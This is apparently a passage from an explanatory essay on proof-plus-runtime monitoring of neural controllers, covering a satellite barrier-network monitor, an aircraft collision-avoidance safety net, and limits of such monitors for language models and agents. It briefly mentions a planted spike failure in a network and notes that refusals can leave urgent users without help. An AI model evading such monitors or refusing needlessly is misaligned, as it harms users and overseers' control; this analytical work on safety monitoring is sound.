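The monitor must look far enough ahead to give the fail-safe time to work. If readings arrive every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the fail-safe needs $h$ seconds, the monitor must look $2\varepsilon + h$ seconds ahead, because one interval may pass before the check finishes and another before the next result. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a fail-safe that takes five seconds, it must look 5.2 seconds ahead.

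The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another while staying within its line of sight. Six numbers describe the approaching satellite's relative position and velocity, and it adjusts its thrust every 0.1 seconds. Before deployment, an existing verifier proved a barrier network with two layers correct in 50 seconds and one with four layers in about four minutes. On a network with eight layers, it stopped after two hours without a proof.

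During operation, the monitor found violations in the eight-layer network in 5 of 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Not every flag means the satellite was heading for danger. A longer horizon includes more states that the satellite could reach but won't, so it exposes more faults in the certificate and probably also interrupts more safe approaches.

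The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100 available. But the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer when the satellite is close to the border, where there are more pieces to verify. The fail-safe may also come too late if the satellite is already about to cross the border.

Unlike verification-guided shielding, this method needs no access to the controller and no analysis before deployment. Without that analysis, the operator doesn't know in advance where the certificate is wrong, and may learn during an approach that the satellite has to abort. Henzinger and colleagues present the method as a complement to verification in advance. An operator could combine the two by verifying as much of the barrier network as possible before launch and using the monitor only for the parts left unverified.

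### Testing every point on a grid

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a method for aircraft collision avoidance that divides inputs between proof and runtime checks point by point. The correct advice, such as "climb" or "turn left", comes from a table that covers every combination of a set of positions and speeds. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GB of memory, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB. Engineers therefore train small networks to reproduce the table, but the networks sometimes give different advice.

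A safety net corrects these errors. Before deployment, the developers run the network on every point in the table and store each point where its advice is wrong, along with the correct advice. In flight, the system rounds its readings to the nearest grid point and checks whether that point is in the stored list. If it is, the system returns the stored advice. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Christensen and colleagues built two demonstration systems. The horizontal one has 40 networks, each with three inputs and covering 53,792 points. The networks match the table on 99.65% of points on average, and the whole system takes up less than 5 MB. The vertical one has nine networks, each with four inputs and covering about four million points. Its networks match the table on 97.77% of points, so the list of errors is much longer and takes up nearly all of the system's 223 MB. Both systems return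 an answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and a collision avoidance system needs only about one answer a second.

The runtime check doesn't have to judge whether the advice is safe, because the developers already know every error. The fallback is also better than the robot's, since it is the correct answer, not just a permitted one. Even a very poor network would produce a correct system, though with a longer list. "Correct" here means the advice agrees with the table, so the method can't detect bad advice in the table itself.

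Christensen and colleagues claim that their method meets a number of objectives in a concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator. They single out three:

- LM-04 asks for a measured limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data.
- LM-10 requires verification of the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 requires the same for the version that will run on the aircraft.

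They argue that the gap in LM-04 is exactly zero because they have tested every input the model can receive, and that the same tests verify the model against the table. This is their reading of EASA's guidance, not a decision by EASA. The agency proposed a revised version of the guidance in June 2026.

The argument is sound for the grid because rounding ensures that the network receives only grid points as inputs. A narrow planted failure between two grid points, such as Eve's spike between 0.7 and 0.7002, would never take effect. But rounding can also change the advice. The horizontal grid has no points between 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so the system treats an aircraft 51,000 feet away as if it were 48,000 feet away. The original tables interpolate between points, and an earlier version of the safety net verified whole boxes of inputs instead of single points. For IMP-11, the developers would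 also have to ensure that the network gives the same advice on the aircraft's processor as in their tests, since differences in how the processor rounds its calculations could change a close decision.

The method works only with few inputs because each added input multiplies the number of grid points. With 40 values per input, three inputs give 64,000 points, four give 2.6 million and ten give about $10^{16}$. The horizontal system avoids two inputs by fixing the speed of both aircraft. Christensen and colleagues estimate that under the full specification, each part of the system that now has 53,792 points would have about 1.2 billion. A computer could still test that many, but the list of corrections might not fit on the aircraft. If the network were still wrong on 0.35% of the points, one part alone would need 4.2 million stored corrections. These would take up nearly 900 MB in the current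 format, although a more compact format could make them more than ten times smaller.

### Whether the scheme carries over to language models

The controllers in Corsi and colleagues' robots include language models, so the scheme can already protect a system that contains one. It works there because the rules concern movement and a separate sensor measures the distances. A model that answers questions or acts online would need its own stated property, a way to tell which region an input lies in, and a safe fallback.

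Some actions have a stated property that can be checked. For example, a company might require that its AI agent never pay a new supplier more than \$500 without a manager's approval. An ordinary program can check every payment against this rule with very little computation, so a proof about the model would add little. Dividing the inputs between proof and runtime checks is useful mainly when the runtime check takes a lot of computation or the operator needs to know in advance how often it will intervene. The program must also get its facts from the company's records. If it relies on the model to report whether a supplier is new, it may apply the rule correctly to false information. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem for cars, where later reasoning can be formally correct about a scene from which the vision system has missed a pedestrian.

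Nobody has a comparable formula for "this answer is harmful". Zheng and colleagues note that even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the circumstances. They suggest using language models to propose formal rules, with independent checks and human review before anyone relies on them. A monitor also has to recognise a violation when it occurs, and *Science of Safe AI* points out that the correct answer is usually unavailable while the system is running. The indoor robot's shield can read a distance from a sensor, but a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers has to estimate whether they are harmful.

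Telling which region an input lies in is even harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, so a developer can't test them all. She can keep a list of prompts known to cause bad answers, but a paraphrase of one won't be on it. Looking a few steps ahead doesn't help much either, because nothing limits the next few words of an answer the way a satellite's thrusters limit where it can be in five seconds, and a single "not" can reverse the answer's meaning.

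The sentence classifiers in the verification contest come closest to having a usable region, because a program can easily check whether the numbers that represent a sentence lie inside a certified box. But current tools can't certify a useful region for a large language model, so every query falls in the uncertified region and needs a runtime check. The classifiers and probes on commercial models already check every query, but without a proof that they catch every harmful answer.

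A chatbot can refuse to answer as a fallback. It can do this for every query in almost no time, but unlike the stored advice in a safety net, a refusal doesn't give the user the right answer. It can be dangerous if someone urgently needs to know what to do after taking too much of a medicine. A fixed message with the number of a poison control centre would be a better fallback for that query, but someone has to prepare it in advance.

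Stopping is riskier for an agent that is partway through a task. If the monitor stops it after it has withdrawn money from one account but before it has paid the money into another, the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started. *Science of Safe AI* lists how to design systems that fail gracefully as an open question. The established solution for bank transfers is to make both steps take effect together or not at all. An agent that sends emails can't use it, because nobody can reliably take back a message that someone has read.
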